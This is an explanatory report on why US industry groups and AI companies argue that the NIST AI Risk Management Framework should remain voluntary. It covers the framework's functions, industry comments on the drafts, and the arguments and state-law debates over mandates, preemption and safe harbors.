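# Why industry groups and AI companies want the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to stay voluntary

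## The framework and the groups that defend it

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is US government guidance on how an organization can find and reduce the risks of the artificial intelligence it builds or uses. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. No general federal law requires private companies to follow it, and the main American business and technology associations want to keep it that way. These include the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) and TechNet. Industry asked for the framework, commented on its drafts and now promotes it, but these groups oppose making it a legal requirement with penalties for companies that do not comply.

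### What NIST asks of an organization

NIST is a science and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials to laboratories and publishes technical guidelines. It does not license AI systems or fine the companies that make them. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) divided its AI work into research and testing, guidelines and standards, and engagement with outside parties. Even its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests the most advanced models, gets access to them through agreements with the developers. A mandate to use the framework would therefore have to come from another body, such as Congress, a state legislature or a regulator with authority over a particular industry.

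The core of the framework is a list of outcomes, which are conditions an organization should be able to show it has met. NIST sorts them under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), a cross-reference between the framework and a privately written set of controls, counts 72 items. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants can illustrate how the outcomes work.

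*Govern* covers the organization's policies, its training and who is responsible for what. One outcome is that the organization understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that apply to its AI. The employer would identify which discrimination and privacy laws cover the ranking of applicants and assign someone to keep up with them. NIST treats this function as applying throughout the other three.

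*Map* concerns context. One of its outcomes is that the organization understands and documents the system's purpose and where it will operate. The employer might record that the software ranks applications for warehouse jobs and that a recruiter reviews the ranking before rejecting anyone. It might also record which applicants an error would harm.

Under *measure*, the organization tests for the risks it has mapped. For instance, it should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The employer could compare how often the software places men and women, or older and younger applicants, near the top of the list.

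Under *Manage*, the organization acts on what it has found. One outcome is that it has a working way to override or switch off a system whose results do not fit its intended use, and that specific people know they are responsible for doing so.

NIST does not tell the employer what result is good enough. It sets no maximum gap between results for men and women, requires no particular test, and leaves the acceptable level of risk to the organization and existing law. Trade groups call the framework non-prescriptive for this reason. They also call it risk-based because it directs more care to systems that can do more harm.

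According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the document is "intended for voluntary use". Organizations can choose whether to adopt it and, if they do, which of its outcomes to pursue, since NIST does not present them as a checklist. NIST also does not audit or certify the result, so two companies can both truthfully say they use the AI RMF while doing very different amounts of work. Industry values this latitude, arguing that AI changes quickly and differs from one use to the next. The same latitude makes the framework difficult to mandate, because a statute that said only "follow the AI RMF" would leave a court to decide what following it means.

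The framework is voluntary, but other laws still apply. The employer in the example must obey discrimination law whether or not it uses the framework.

NIST has extended the framework without rewriting it, mainly through profiles that apply the four functions to one technology or setting. It released a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note in April 2026 for another on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. A companion Playbook suggests actions for achieving the framework's outcomes.

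### How industry helped bring it about

In June 2023, Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn asked what businesses were doing to put the new framework into practice. The reply from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) is the fullest account of industry's part in the framework. The Chamber wrote that it first called for an AI risk management framework in 2020 and then supported the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill and which took effect in January 2021.

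In that law, Congress directed NIST to work with public and private organizations on a "voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI. NIST was therefore following Congress's instruction when it made the framework voluntary. Those who now want a mandate are asking Congress to go further than it did in 2021.

NIST then asked for comments four times, and the Chamber answered each time:

| Stage | Date of the Chamber's comments |
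|---|---|
| Request for information | September 15, 2021 |
| Concept paper | January 25, 2022 |
| First draft | April 29, 2022 |
| Second draft | September 29, 2022 |

The Chamber added that NIST had cited it several times when summarizing the first round, and that the Commerce Department had invited it to speak at the launch in January 2023. At the launch, the Chamber promised to teach local chambers and small businesses how to use the framework.

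This is a lobby's description of its own influence. It shows that the Chamber took part throughout, but not how much of the final text came from the Chamber or from business in general. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) lists about ninety entries. They include comments from BSA, ITI, the Chamber, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mozilla, the Urban Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology), researchers at UC Berkeley, a German federal agency and many private individuals. TechNet is not on the list. Industry was a large and organized presence in an open process, but that does not mean it wrote the framework.

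### The Cybersecurity Framework as the model

In the same 2023 letter, the Chamber cited the NIST Cybersecurity Framework as a model, calling it the "gold standard" for data protection in the United States.

That framework grew out of a failed bill on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which the Chamber opposed and the Senate blocked in 2012. President Obama responded in February 2013 with an executive order telling NIST to develop a voluntary framework with industry, and NIST published it a year later. Like the later AI RMF, it lists outcomes, groups them under a few functions and leaves the methods to the organization. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication, lists the current version's six functions as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

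The two frameworks have since begun to overlap. In December 2025 NIST published a preliminary draft that applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft covers the security of AI systems and the use of AI in cyber defense, and the underlying framework remains voluntary.

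The Cybersecurity Framework became mandatory for federal agencies in May 2017, when President Trump signed an executive order requiring the head of each agency to use it to manage the agency's cybersecurity risk. It remained voluntary for private companies.

For the trade groups, the history shows that a framework can spread widely without a general mandate on business. But it also shows that a government can make such a framework mandatory without first rewriting it as detailed rules. The AI RMF's voluntary design therefore doesn't prove that a mandate would be unworkable. The comparison has limits, since an agency head answers to the White House, while a company under a mandate would answer to a regulator or a court and could face a penalty. The Chamber used "gold standard" as a judgment about reputation, and its letter cited no evidence that organizations using the framework suffer fewer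 or less damaging attacks.

### Whom the groups represent

The four associations speak for different parts of American business, and their memberships overlap.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business federation with members in every sector, most of which use AI without developing it. It set up an AI working group in 2019 that had more than 160 companies and associations by June 2023, according to the Chamber. The Chamber does not publish a full member list, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which AI developers support its positions.

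BSA represents companies that sell software to other businesses. Its members in 2025 included Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. It wants the framework to stay voluntary, but it also asks Congress to impose some binding duties.

ITI represents hardware, software and internet companies, and its members have included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. TechNet is a network of technology executives that lobbies in Washington and the state capitals. Its members have included Amazon, Google and Meta.

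One developer can belong to several of these groups, as Microsoft has belonged to both BSA and ITI, so a letter with many signatures may represent fewer independent views than it appears to.

BSA and ITI also wanted NIST's work with companies beyond the framework to stay voluntary. In 2025 the Trump administration turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into CAISI. CIO Dive reported that BSA's Aaron Cooper recalled the association's work with NIST on early AI practices and offered to share what it had learned, and that ITI welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

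### The letter of February 2026

The administration's plans for the framework were less welcome. In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF. The revision is to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page.

On February 12, 2026, ten trade groups wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST. BSA's *Industry Groups* (2026), the announcement of the letter, names them all:

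- Alliance for Automotive Innovation
- Alliance for Digital Innovation
- American Bankers Association
- Business Software Alliance (BSA)
- Consumer Technology Association
- CTIA, which represents the wireless industry
- Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)
- NCTA – The Internet & Television Association
- Software & Information Industry Association
- TechNet

Five of the ten signatories had commented on the first draft in 2022: the carmakers' alliance, BSA, the Consumer Technology Association, CTIA and ITI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not sign, but that is weak evidence of disagreement because it warmly defended a voluntary framework in 2023.

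The groups were responding to a planned rewrite of the framework. No proposal to make it mandatory was under consideration, so their letter is better read as a defense of a government document than as resistance to regulation. They asked Lutnick to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions." According to BSA's summary, they described it as a common language within companies and an aid to doing business across borders. To appeal to the administration, they also called the framework "the ideal vehicle" for its priorities, including fewer regulatory barriers, according to Axios' *Industry urges Lutnick to keep AI risk framework* (2026).

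BSA reported no objection from the groups to the deletions the White House ordered, which the letter calls "targeted modifications". But some of the deletions affect the structure the groups want to protect. The govern function in version 1.0 includes an entire category of outcomes on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the teams that manage AI risk. The White House's instruction did not name bias testing, so the fairness outcome in the hiring example may remain in the revised text.

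The groups' most practical point was that companies have "invested heavily" in implementing the framework. A company that has arranged its internal reviews, staff training and supplier questionnaires around the four functions would have to redo much of that work if NIST rearranged them. The claim is plausible, though BSA gave no figure for the investment in its announcement. But it is an argument for keeping the framework stable, which is a separate question from whether it should stay voluntary. If large companies have already paid to implement the framework, a mandate would add less to their costs than to those of companies that have not started. It would also expose all companies to the risk of a penalty and remove their freedom to choose among the framework's outcomes.

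### Where the revision stands

Axios reported in February 2026 that lobbyists expected a revised version of the framework soon. NIST listed a "Revised NIST AI RMF" as upcoming work in its March slides, and its online resource center for the framework describes a revised version as in progress. As of early December 2026, no revised version appears to have come out.

President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI, but some still use the old term, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST has begun to use the new abbreviation, which appears in the title of a draft on testing, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), that it opened for comment on November 24. The next edition of the AI RMF may therefore have a different name.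 For now, companies use version 1.0, which is also the version state lawmakers were working from when they began to write the framework into law.

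## Flexibility, the pace of change and the cost to innovation

The trade groups made most of their case against prescriptive rules in comments filed between August 2021 and September 2022, while NIST was drafting the framework. Congress had already told NIST to make the document voluntary, so few of them argued directly against a mandate. But their comments contain four arguments that bear on one: AI has too many uses for a single set of requirements, nobody can yet measure many of its risks, often no single company controls a system from start to finish, and heavy requirements would slow innovation.

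### Many uses, very different stakes

Companies use AI both to screen job applicants and to spot scratched parts on an assembly line. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework Request for Information* (2021) that this variety makes a "one-size-fits-all and prescriptive framework" particularly unsuitable. It added that many promising uses improve a company's internal processes and pose little risk to individuals.

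A year later ITI contrasted systems that affect people, such as face recognition and hiring software, with systems that analyze weather data or find defects on a factory floor. A privacy review makes sense for hiring software but is unnecessary for weather readings passed between machines, which contain nothing private. ITI argued that requiring the same steps for both would burden companies "with no corresponding benefit". ITI asked NIST to let each organization decide which of its systems the framework covers.

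BSA said in its April 2022 comments to NIST that ordinary office software contains so many AI features, down to font recognition and spam detection, that no organization could assess them all.

All of this is true, but it supports a narrow law as well as it supports no law. A legislature could require assessments for high-risk uses and exempt spam filters. The groups' own proposals could help it write such a law. The Chamber recommended a "risk triage" to separate low-risk uses from high-risk ones. BSA proposed questions for identifying "consequential" systems, including whether a system has legal effects on people or helps decide their eligibility for important opportunities. BSA meant these questions to help companies set priorities, but a legislator could use them almost unchanged to define a high-risk use.

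The line is harder to draw than the factory example suggests, because a system that handles no personal data can still hurt people. ITI (2021) had itself described AI that makes a manufacturing system malfunction and injures someone in the plant.

It also matters who decides which systems are covered. A company that leaves its hiring software out of a voluntary framework loses some of the framework's benefit, but the same freedom under a mandate would let it exempt the system that most needs review. The argument that AI systems vary too much for uniform requirements is therefore strong against a law that applies every outcome in the framework to every system, but weak against one that covers only high-risk uses.

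### Risks that nobody can yet measure

When NIST wrote the Cybersecurity Framework, it could point companies to standards based on what ITI called "multiple decades of real-world experience". AI had no comparable standards in 2021. ITI saw no consensus on what fairness means for an AI system, or on what counts as a reasonable effort to reduce bias. Google's *Request for Information* (2021), a response to NIST's first call for comments, similarly says there were few widely accepted metrics for comparing the benefits and risks of AI systems.

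Differences in how companies define fairness matter more when the law imposes penalties. Suppose two companies test the same hiring software. One defines fairness as selecting the same share of male and female applicants, and the other as being equally accurate for both. The software can pass one test and fail the other. A law that required "fair" software without defining fairness would punish companies for guessing the wrong definition.

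The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned NIST against "premature requirements" for concepts such as explainability and auditability, and wanted it to focus on specific harms like unlawful discrimination. ITI (2022) asked NIST in April of that year to state that being unable to measure a risk does not make the risk "high or infinite", and that missing data should not justify halting a technology.

NIST included a similar sentence in version 1.0 of the AI RMF, but wrote that the inability to measure risk does not imply that a system poses "either high or low risk". This rules out a presumption of danger, as ITI wanted, but also a presumption of safety. NIST also expects organizations to document the risks they cannot measure, and advises them to stop development and deployment safely when risks are unacceptable, for instance when catastrophic risks are present.

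The case for acting without good measurements is strongest for rare disasters. They leave little data, so companies that waited for reliable measurements would take longest to address the worst risks. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), written for the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, Schuett and Anderljung asked NIST to put more emphasis on rare, severe risks. The Foundation for American Innovation made the same request in *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022).

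Existing law also shows that a legislature can act before a concept has fully matured. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, whatever software they use, and unfinished research on explainability does not excuse them. The duty is workable because it is narrow. Congress specified what the lender owes and to whom, and did not demand a full account of how the model works.

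NIST has done some of the work that ITI found missing. In 2025 it began writing "zero drafts" on testing AI systems and on documenting datasets and models. Standards bodies can develop these early texts into formal standards. In January 2026 CAISI published draft practices for running automated benchmark tests on language models. NIST's November 2026 draft covers uplift, which is how much a system adds to what a person could do without it.

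Evaluators now have more shared methods than they had in 2021, though much of this guidance is still in draft. It covers how to run a test rather than what result is good enough for a hiring tool or a loan model.

In *DM feedback on the NIST AI RMF second draft*, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, supported voluntary standards because in many areas the field was not mature enough for anyone to design appropriate regulation. It added that the norms could later "mature into regulatory requirements" if needed. On this view, the measurement argument is a reason to delay regulation, and it gets weaker as standards improve. ITI and the Chamber did not tell NIST what level of maturity would satisfy them.

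### The bank and the model it did not build

BSA (2022) objected that NIST's second draft seemed to assume that whoever used the framework had "full visibility into and control over" the whole life of an AI system. The map function, for example, covered both the setting in which a company would use a system and the selection of the data behind it, but knowledge of these is often split between two companies.

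Suppose a bank buys access to a general-purpose language model and uses it to assess loan applications. The table divides the work according to the roles that BSA, Microsoft (2022) and Google's *Request for Information* (2022) described.

| Framework step | What the bank can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Govern: training and information | Train loan officers to use and question the model's output | Explain the model's capabilities and limits |
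| Map: purpose and setting | Record which loans the model assesses and who reviews its output | Describe intended and foreseeable uses in general terms |
| Map: training data | Examine only the data it adds itself | Document how it selected the original data and whom the data represent |
| Measure: testing before use | Test the model and its loan officers together on the bank's own applications | Test the model's general performance |
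| Measure: monitoring in use | Track approvals, repayments and complaints | Often very little, because it lacks the bank's records |
| Manage: correcting a fault | Override the model or stop using it for loans | Retrain or withdraw the underlying model |

DeepMind gave an example of why developers and the organizations using their systems need to work together. A loan-approval system may favor certain groups in ways that become visible only over a long period. The bank would have the records needed to notice the pattern, but if the cause lay in the original training data, only the developer could trace it.

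The division of responsibility also shifts when the customer changes the product. IBM (2021) noted that clients train many of its general-purpose tools on their own data. If a bank retrains a model on its past loans, it takes on part of the developer's role and may introduce bias from its earlier decisions. BSA therefore wanted NIST to describe risk management as a shared responsibility without drawing "bright lines" between the parties.

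A statute could assign duties by role instead of requiring the bank to follow the whole framework, parts of which it cannot carry out. Microsoft had already outlined a division in which developers and deployers would both test the system and consider its effects on people, deployers would train their staff, and developers would supply information about performance.

A voluntary framework doesn't solve this problem either. The bank still needs the developer's documentation, and the developer can refuse to provide it. NIST acknowledges in version 1.0 that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk. A large bank might be able to negotiate for the information in its contract, but a small credit union probably could not. Split control is therefore a reason both to avoid putting every duty on deployers and to put some on developers.

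Several commenters emphasized the deployer's share of responsibility. Amazon Web Services proposed text giving the deployer responsibility for creating a trustworthy system for its particular use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote in its *C TEC RFI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) that a user who turns a general-purpose tool into a high-risk system should meet the requirements for such systems. That is reasonable for choices the bank makes, such as letting the model reject applicants without human review, but it does not help with a flaw the bank cannot see. Amazon sells AI models to other businesses, so it has an interest in where the responsibility falls.

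Banking offers a partial precedent. IBM and the Chamber both pointed NIST to the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on managing the risks of financial models, which IBM called an effective example of "soft law", meaning informal guidance and standards. The guidance expected banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built, and to seek evidence of testing from the vendor. Banks could work with models even when they shared control with a vendor, but bank examiners supervised them, and the AI RMF has no equivalent supervision.

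### What a mandate might cost

TechNet (2023) made the innovation argument in its reply to Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn. It urged the federal government to avoid "blanket prohibitions and overly prescriptive requirements" and warned that foreign competitors, especially China, were trying to overtake the United States.

The argument assumes that binding duties would slow American companies and that Chinese companies would not face a similar burden. TechNet reported that North America took about 43 percent of global AI revenue in 2021, and that Chinese spending would reach $14.75 billion in 2023, about a tenth of the world total. It also reported that 58 percent of companies in China were deploying AI, against 25 percent in the United States. These figures measure market size and AI adoption but not the effect of any regulation on them, so they do not test either assumption.

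The adoption figures don't fit the argument well, because the country that was behind had no general AI mandate. China was also writing its own rules. ITI had told NIST in 2021 about draft regulations in Shenzhen that would create an approval process for AI products and services. TechNet therefore could not simply assume that China was lightly regulated, though none of this proves that regulation is harmless.

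TechNet objected to certain kinds of rules more than to regulation itself. Its example of a harmful policy was a proposed six-month pause in AI development, which is far more drastic than a duty to assess and document risks. In the same letter, it advised that any future AI regulations use the AI RMF as a model.

Google made a better case in its 2021 comments, when it asked NIST to consider what is lost by not using AI. If an imperfect system does a life-saving task better than current practice, delaying its use does harm. This concern is serious when a law forbids use until an official approves it. It is a weaker objection to requiring organizations to follow the framework, because NIST says in version 1.0 that managing the risks of a system that replaces human work requires a human baseline. A hospital following that advice would have to compare the system's errors with those its staff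 already make.

In its comments on the second draft, *CTEC RFI Response RMF 9 29 22* (2022), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also noted that small companies have fewer resources and asked how they could phase the framework in. The Chamber didn't estimate the cost, but its concern is plausible because writing policies and hiring people to test systems takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. A legislature could respond by giving small companies a longer deadline or lighter duties.

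Flexibility has drawbacks for small companies too. Google told NIST that it had a central team to review its AI projects. A company with twenty employees would have to work out for itself which of the framework's 72 outcomes apply and how to test for them. TechNet asked NIST for examples of American legal requirements and best practices because smaller developers would find them helpful. Some of these developers might prefer a short list of clear duties.

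In its 2021 letter, the Chamber rejected the view that formal processes and governance stifle innovation, saying that research "has shown the opposite". It cited no study and was writing about processes that companies design for themselves. But if it was right, paperwork is not the main way a mandate would hold back innovation. The harm would have to come from compulsion, through the need for legal advice, inflexible deadlines and fear of penalties. Neither TechNet nor the Chamber gave NIST or the senators evidence of how large these effects would be.

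### What the developers told NIST

The largest AI developers said less about voluntary status than their trade associations did. NIST asked about matters such as the first draft's flexibility and what it lacked, but not whether the framework should be mandatory, so a company's silence on that point is weak evidence of its view.

Google and Microsoft commented on both the first and second drafts, IBM and OpenAI only on the first, and Amazon Web Services only on the second, according to NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. The responses varied widely. IBM (2022) discussed who should set acceptable levels of risk, while OpenAI's *Comments on the March 17, 2022 Initial Draft* made a single substantive request.

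| Developer | On voluntary status in 2022 | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Explicit support for a voluntary, flexible framework | Clearer definitions and roles, and recognition of trade-offs |
| DeepMind (owned by Google) | Explicit support, with regulation possible later | A profile for general-purpose systems, and case studies |
| IBM | No explicit position; supported flexibility and opposed "overly prescriptive requirements" | Separate terms for those who provide AI and those who deploy it |
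| Microsoft | No explicit position; preferred outcomes to prescriptive requirements | Impact assessments, inventories of AI systems and executive responsibility |
| Amazon Web Services | No explicit position; opposed a one-size-fits-all approach | Line edits, including less testing for low-risk uses |
| OpenAI | No position | Alignment with human values and intentions as a guiding principle |

Only Google and its laboratory expressly backed a voluntary approach in these comments. Google had gone further in 2021, when it argued that self-regulation and co-regulation could adapt in a way that "static regulation" could not. IBM and Microsoft supported a flexible design, which a mandate could also provide by letting companies choose their methods.

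However, three of Microsoft's proposals for improving the voluntary guidance would make a later mandate easier to write. In April 2022 it told NIST that high-risk systems should be subject to "robust safeguards" and that every organization would have to meet some baseline. It also asked for standardized test methods.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

The looseness that lets the framework fit any company would also make compliance hard for a regulator to check.

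Industry commenters saw part of this problem themselves. In April 2022 ITI said the first draft was not "specific enough to enable effective implementation". BSA wanted the framework to be both flexible and specific, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for more discussion of how an organization would demonstrate the governance outcomes. DeepMind worried instead that too much detail in the companion Playbook could make the framework look like a box-checking exercise. NIST has since added guidance on using the framework but has not set a minimum standard for meeting it.

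The groups' requests would loosen the framework further if a legislature wrote them all into law. ITI wanted each company to choose which systems to cover. The Chamber wanted companies to define their own tolerance for risk and referred to high-risk AI "as defined by the company". BSA and the Chamber wanted NIST to make clear that a company's own staff could do the auditing. The Chamber later suggested replacing "auditing" with "assessment" because auditors lacked robust technical standards. BSA also wanted "external stakeholders" to include employees outside the team that built or deployed the system.

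The American Civil Liberties Union, by contrast, argued that communities affected by AI should be "key decision-makers" rather than just being consulted.

Each industry request is reasonable for a tool that a company uses for its own benefit. But if a mandate included all of them, a regulator could check little more than whether a company had followed its own choices. Opponents of a mandate can argue that this makes the AI RMF unsuitable as law. Critics of the voluntary approach can argue that, for the same reason, a company's claim to follow the framework means little more than that it followed its own choices.

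Outsiders can still compare a company's practices with the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* does this for OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4. Such a review can reveal missing steps, but without a threshold for acceptable risk, it cannot show that a model was safe enough to release.

Regulators have dealt with this by turning parts of a flexible framework into specific duties. Faegre Drinker's *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment*, a 2022 law firm note, cites New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial companies as an example of a rule that drew on a NIST framework. Among other things, New York required companies to designate a chief information security officer and report certain incidents within 72 hours. An examiner can check both without judging the company's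 whole approach to risk.

Some of Microsoft's suggestions could work the same way for AI. A regulator could check whether the bank keeps an inventory of its AI systems, has completed an impact assessment for its loan model and has made an executive responsible for the result. The bank could do all three and still use a model that treats some applicants unfairly. To catch that, someone would have to decide how large a difference between groups is too large. NIST left that decision to others, and IBM agreed that NIST should.

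## State laws, federal preemption and the framework as a safe harbor

A state legislature can give the AI RMF legal force without waiting for Congress, either by requiring companies to use the framework or by giving legal protection to those that do. It can also ignore the framework and write its own rules. Industry calls the resulting mix of state laws a patchwork and wants Congress to replace it with a single national policy.

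### The patchwork argument and its price tag

In September 2021 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told NIST that a "growing patchwork" of local, state, federal and international rules made it harder for companies to manage AI risks. It suggested closer adherence to international standards as a remedy.

TechNet made a similar complaint in May 2023, telling Senators Hickenlooper and Blackburn that 50 state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion of it falling on small businesses. The figure came from a January 2022 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF started with the expected cost of California's privacy law, including compliance work and lost business, and extended the estimate to the other states. It then counted only the costs that each state's law would impose on companies outside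 that state, which came to roughly $100 billion a year, or $1 trillion over a decade.

The estimate is for privacy laws and assumes that every state passes one. It can't simply be applied to AI laws, which cover different companies and require different work. TechNet gave no cost estimate for AI laws, either in that letter or when it argued for preemption of state AI laws in 2025. Instead, TechNet (2025) counted nearly 700 AI bills that state lawmakers had introduced in 2024, with differing definitions and disclosure requirements. That count measures legislative interest more than cost, since a bill that fails imposes no duties.

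Cost figures are also missing for individual state laws. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its new AI rules would cost businesses.

Even so, state rules do differ. Colorado's law and California's regulations on automated decisions are both due to take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their thresholds as vastly different. California's regulations, for instance, apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law already covers. An employer hiring in both states will have to check separately whether each set of rules applies to its software.

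### One national rule could still be binding

Differing state laws are a reason to have one national rule, but not a reason to prefer a voluntary rule to a mandatory one. If Congress displaced every state AI law, companies would no longer face different AI laws in different states, whether or not Congress also required them to follow the AI RMF.

The AI RMF is guidance, so it cannot preempt state laws. Keeping it voluntary does not reduce the patchwork of state laws unless Congress also passes a preemption statute. A voluntary framework may also give states more reason to legislate, because it imposes no federal duty.

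A single federal law can also be expensive. In 2019 ITIF estimated that a strict federal privacy law, modeled on California's and Europe's, would cost about $122 billion a year, more than its later estimate for the out-of-state costs of 50 separate laws. The two estimates measure different things, but they suggest that cost depends at least as much on what the rules require as on how many there are.

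States can also reduce duplication themselves. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have accepted a reasonably similar impact assessment that a company had completed for another law. Its 2026 replacement lets a lender rely on the notice it already sends under federal credit law if that notice also meets the state's requirements. Texas bars its cities and counties from adopting their own AI rules. Such provisions remove some of the repeated work that the Chamber and TechNet complain about, though they don't make state laws uniform.

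### What industry asked of Washington

In October 2023 TechNet asked for one federal AI framework to prevent a patchwork of laws, and for the government to promote the AI RMF as a "voluntary model". In its March 2025 comments on the administration's AI Action Plan, TechNet went further and called for a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) until the country had national standards. It also proposed that companies voluntarily share information and access on national security risks in exchange for federal guardrails that preempt restrictive state laws. TechNet would still have let states address high-risk consumer uses that no existing regulation covers.

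OpenAI proposed a similar exchange in its comments that month, and Google asked for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. But when Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that summer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed it and called for a federal transparency standard. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a national policy framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that it considered unduly burdensome, while keeping states' general laws, such as those on fraud and child safety. It favored existing agencies and voluntary, industry-led standards over a new AI regulator. The White House framework was a recommendation and did not displace any state laws. The Electronic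 Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested each federal preemption effort since December 2025. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a House draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state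 laws* (2026). The draft shows that people can oppose a patchwork of state laws and still support federal mandates. Its rejection suggests that it is hard to get Democrats to support preemption even when it comes with federal duties.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what they would demand of developers:

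- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others.

This is nearly the reverse of what TechNet requested in 2025, because companies would get a federal regulator and still have to follow state laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections, though she thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

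### How a safe harbor works

While Congress argues, states have tried using the AI RMF as a safe harbor, which falls between guidance and a mandate. A safe harbor starts with a legal duty, such as a ban on discrimination. The legislature then names a standard and the legal protection a company gets for following it. The company decides whether to follow the standard. If the state sues, the company produces its records and claims the protection, and a court decides whether it has met the conditions.

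| | If a company ignores the framework | If it follows the framework and someone is still harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain guidance | No penalty for ignoring it | No automatic protection |
| Safe harbor | No penalty for ignoring it, but no protection either | Protection from some or all liability under that law |
| Mandate | A penalty, even if nobody is harmed | Protection only if the law provides it |

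The form of protection determines who has to prove what. With an affirmative defense, the company has to prove that it met the conditions, and if it succeeds, the state's claim fails. With a rebuttable presumption, the court starts by assuming that the company took reasonable care, and the state has to prove otherwise.

### What Texas gives a company

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149) took effect on January 1, 2026. Among other things, it forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, though state licensing agencies have a supporting role.

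One clause in the enforcement section of the Texas law bars courts from finding a company liable if it discovers a violation through an internal review and "substantially complies" with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognized AI risk framework. The core AI RMF presumably qualifies as one, although the law names only the profile.

The Texas Act's protection for companies that follow the NIST framework is less valuable because they can get the same protection in other ways. A company also escapes liability if it discovers the violation through testing, through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, or by following state agency guidelines, and none of these requires the NIST framework. The Act also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows a framework.

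Oddly, this clause also refers only to discovering the violation, not to fixing it. A separate provision bars the attorney general from suing a company that fixes the problem within 60 days of receiving notice. A court might be reluctant to protect a company that found a violation and did not fix it, but the text of the defense does not expressly exclude such a company.

### What Colorado offered, then withdrew

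Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in May 2024, gave the AI RMF a much larger role (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). Companies that deployed high-risk systems would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most would also have needed a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) or a comparable framework. This part of the law came close to making the AI RMF mandatory, although companies could choose another framework.

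A deployer that met all of its duties would have earned a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. Those duties included annual impact assessments, notices to consumers and a chance to appeal adverse decisions. Following the AI RMF alone would not have earned the presumption.

Colorado's law also gave developers and deployers an affirmative defense. To use it, a company had to discover a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cure it, and otherwise comply with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. The company bore the burden of proof. These conditions were demanding, but the effect of meeting them was strong, and *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, a note by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, called the law's protections "strong safe harbors".

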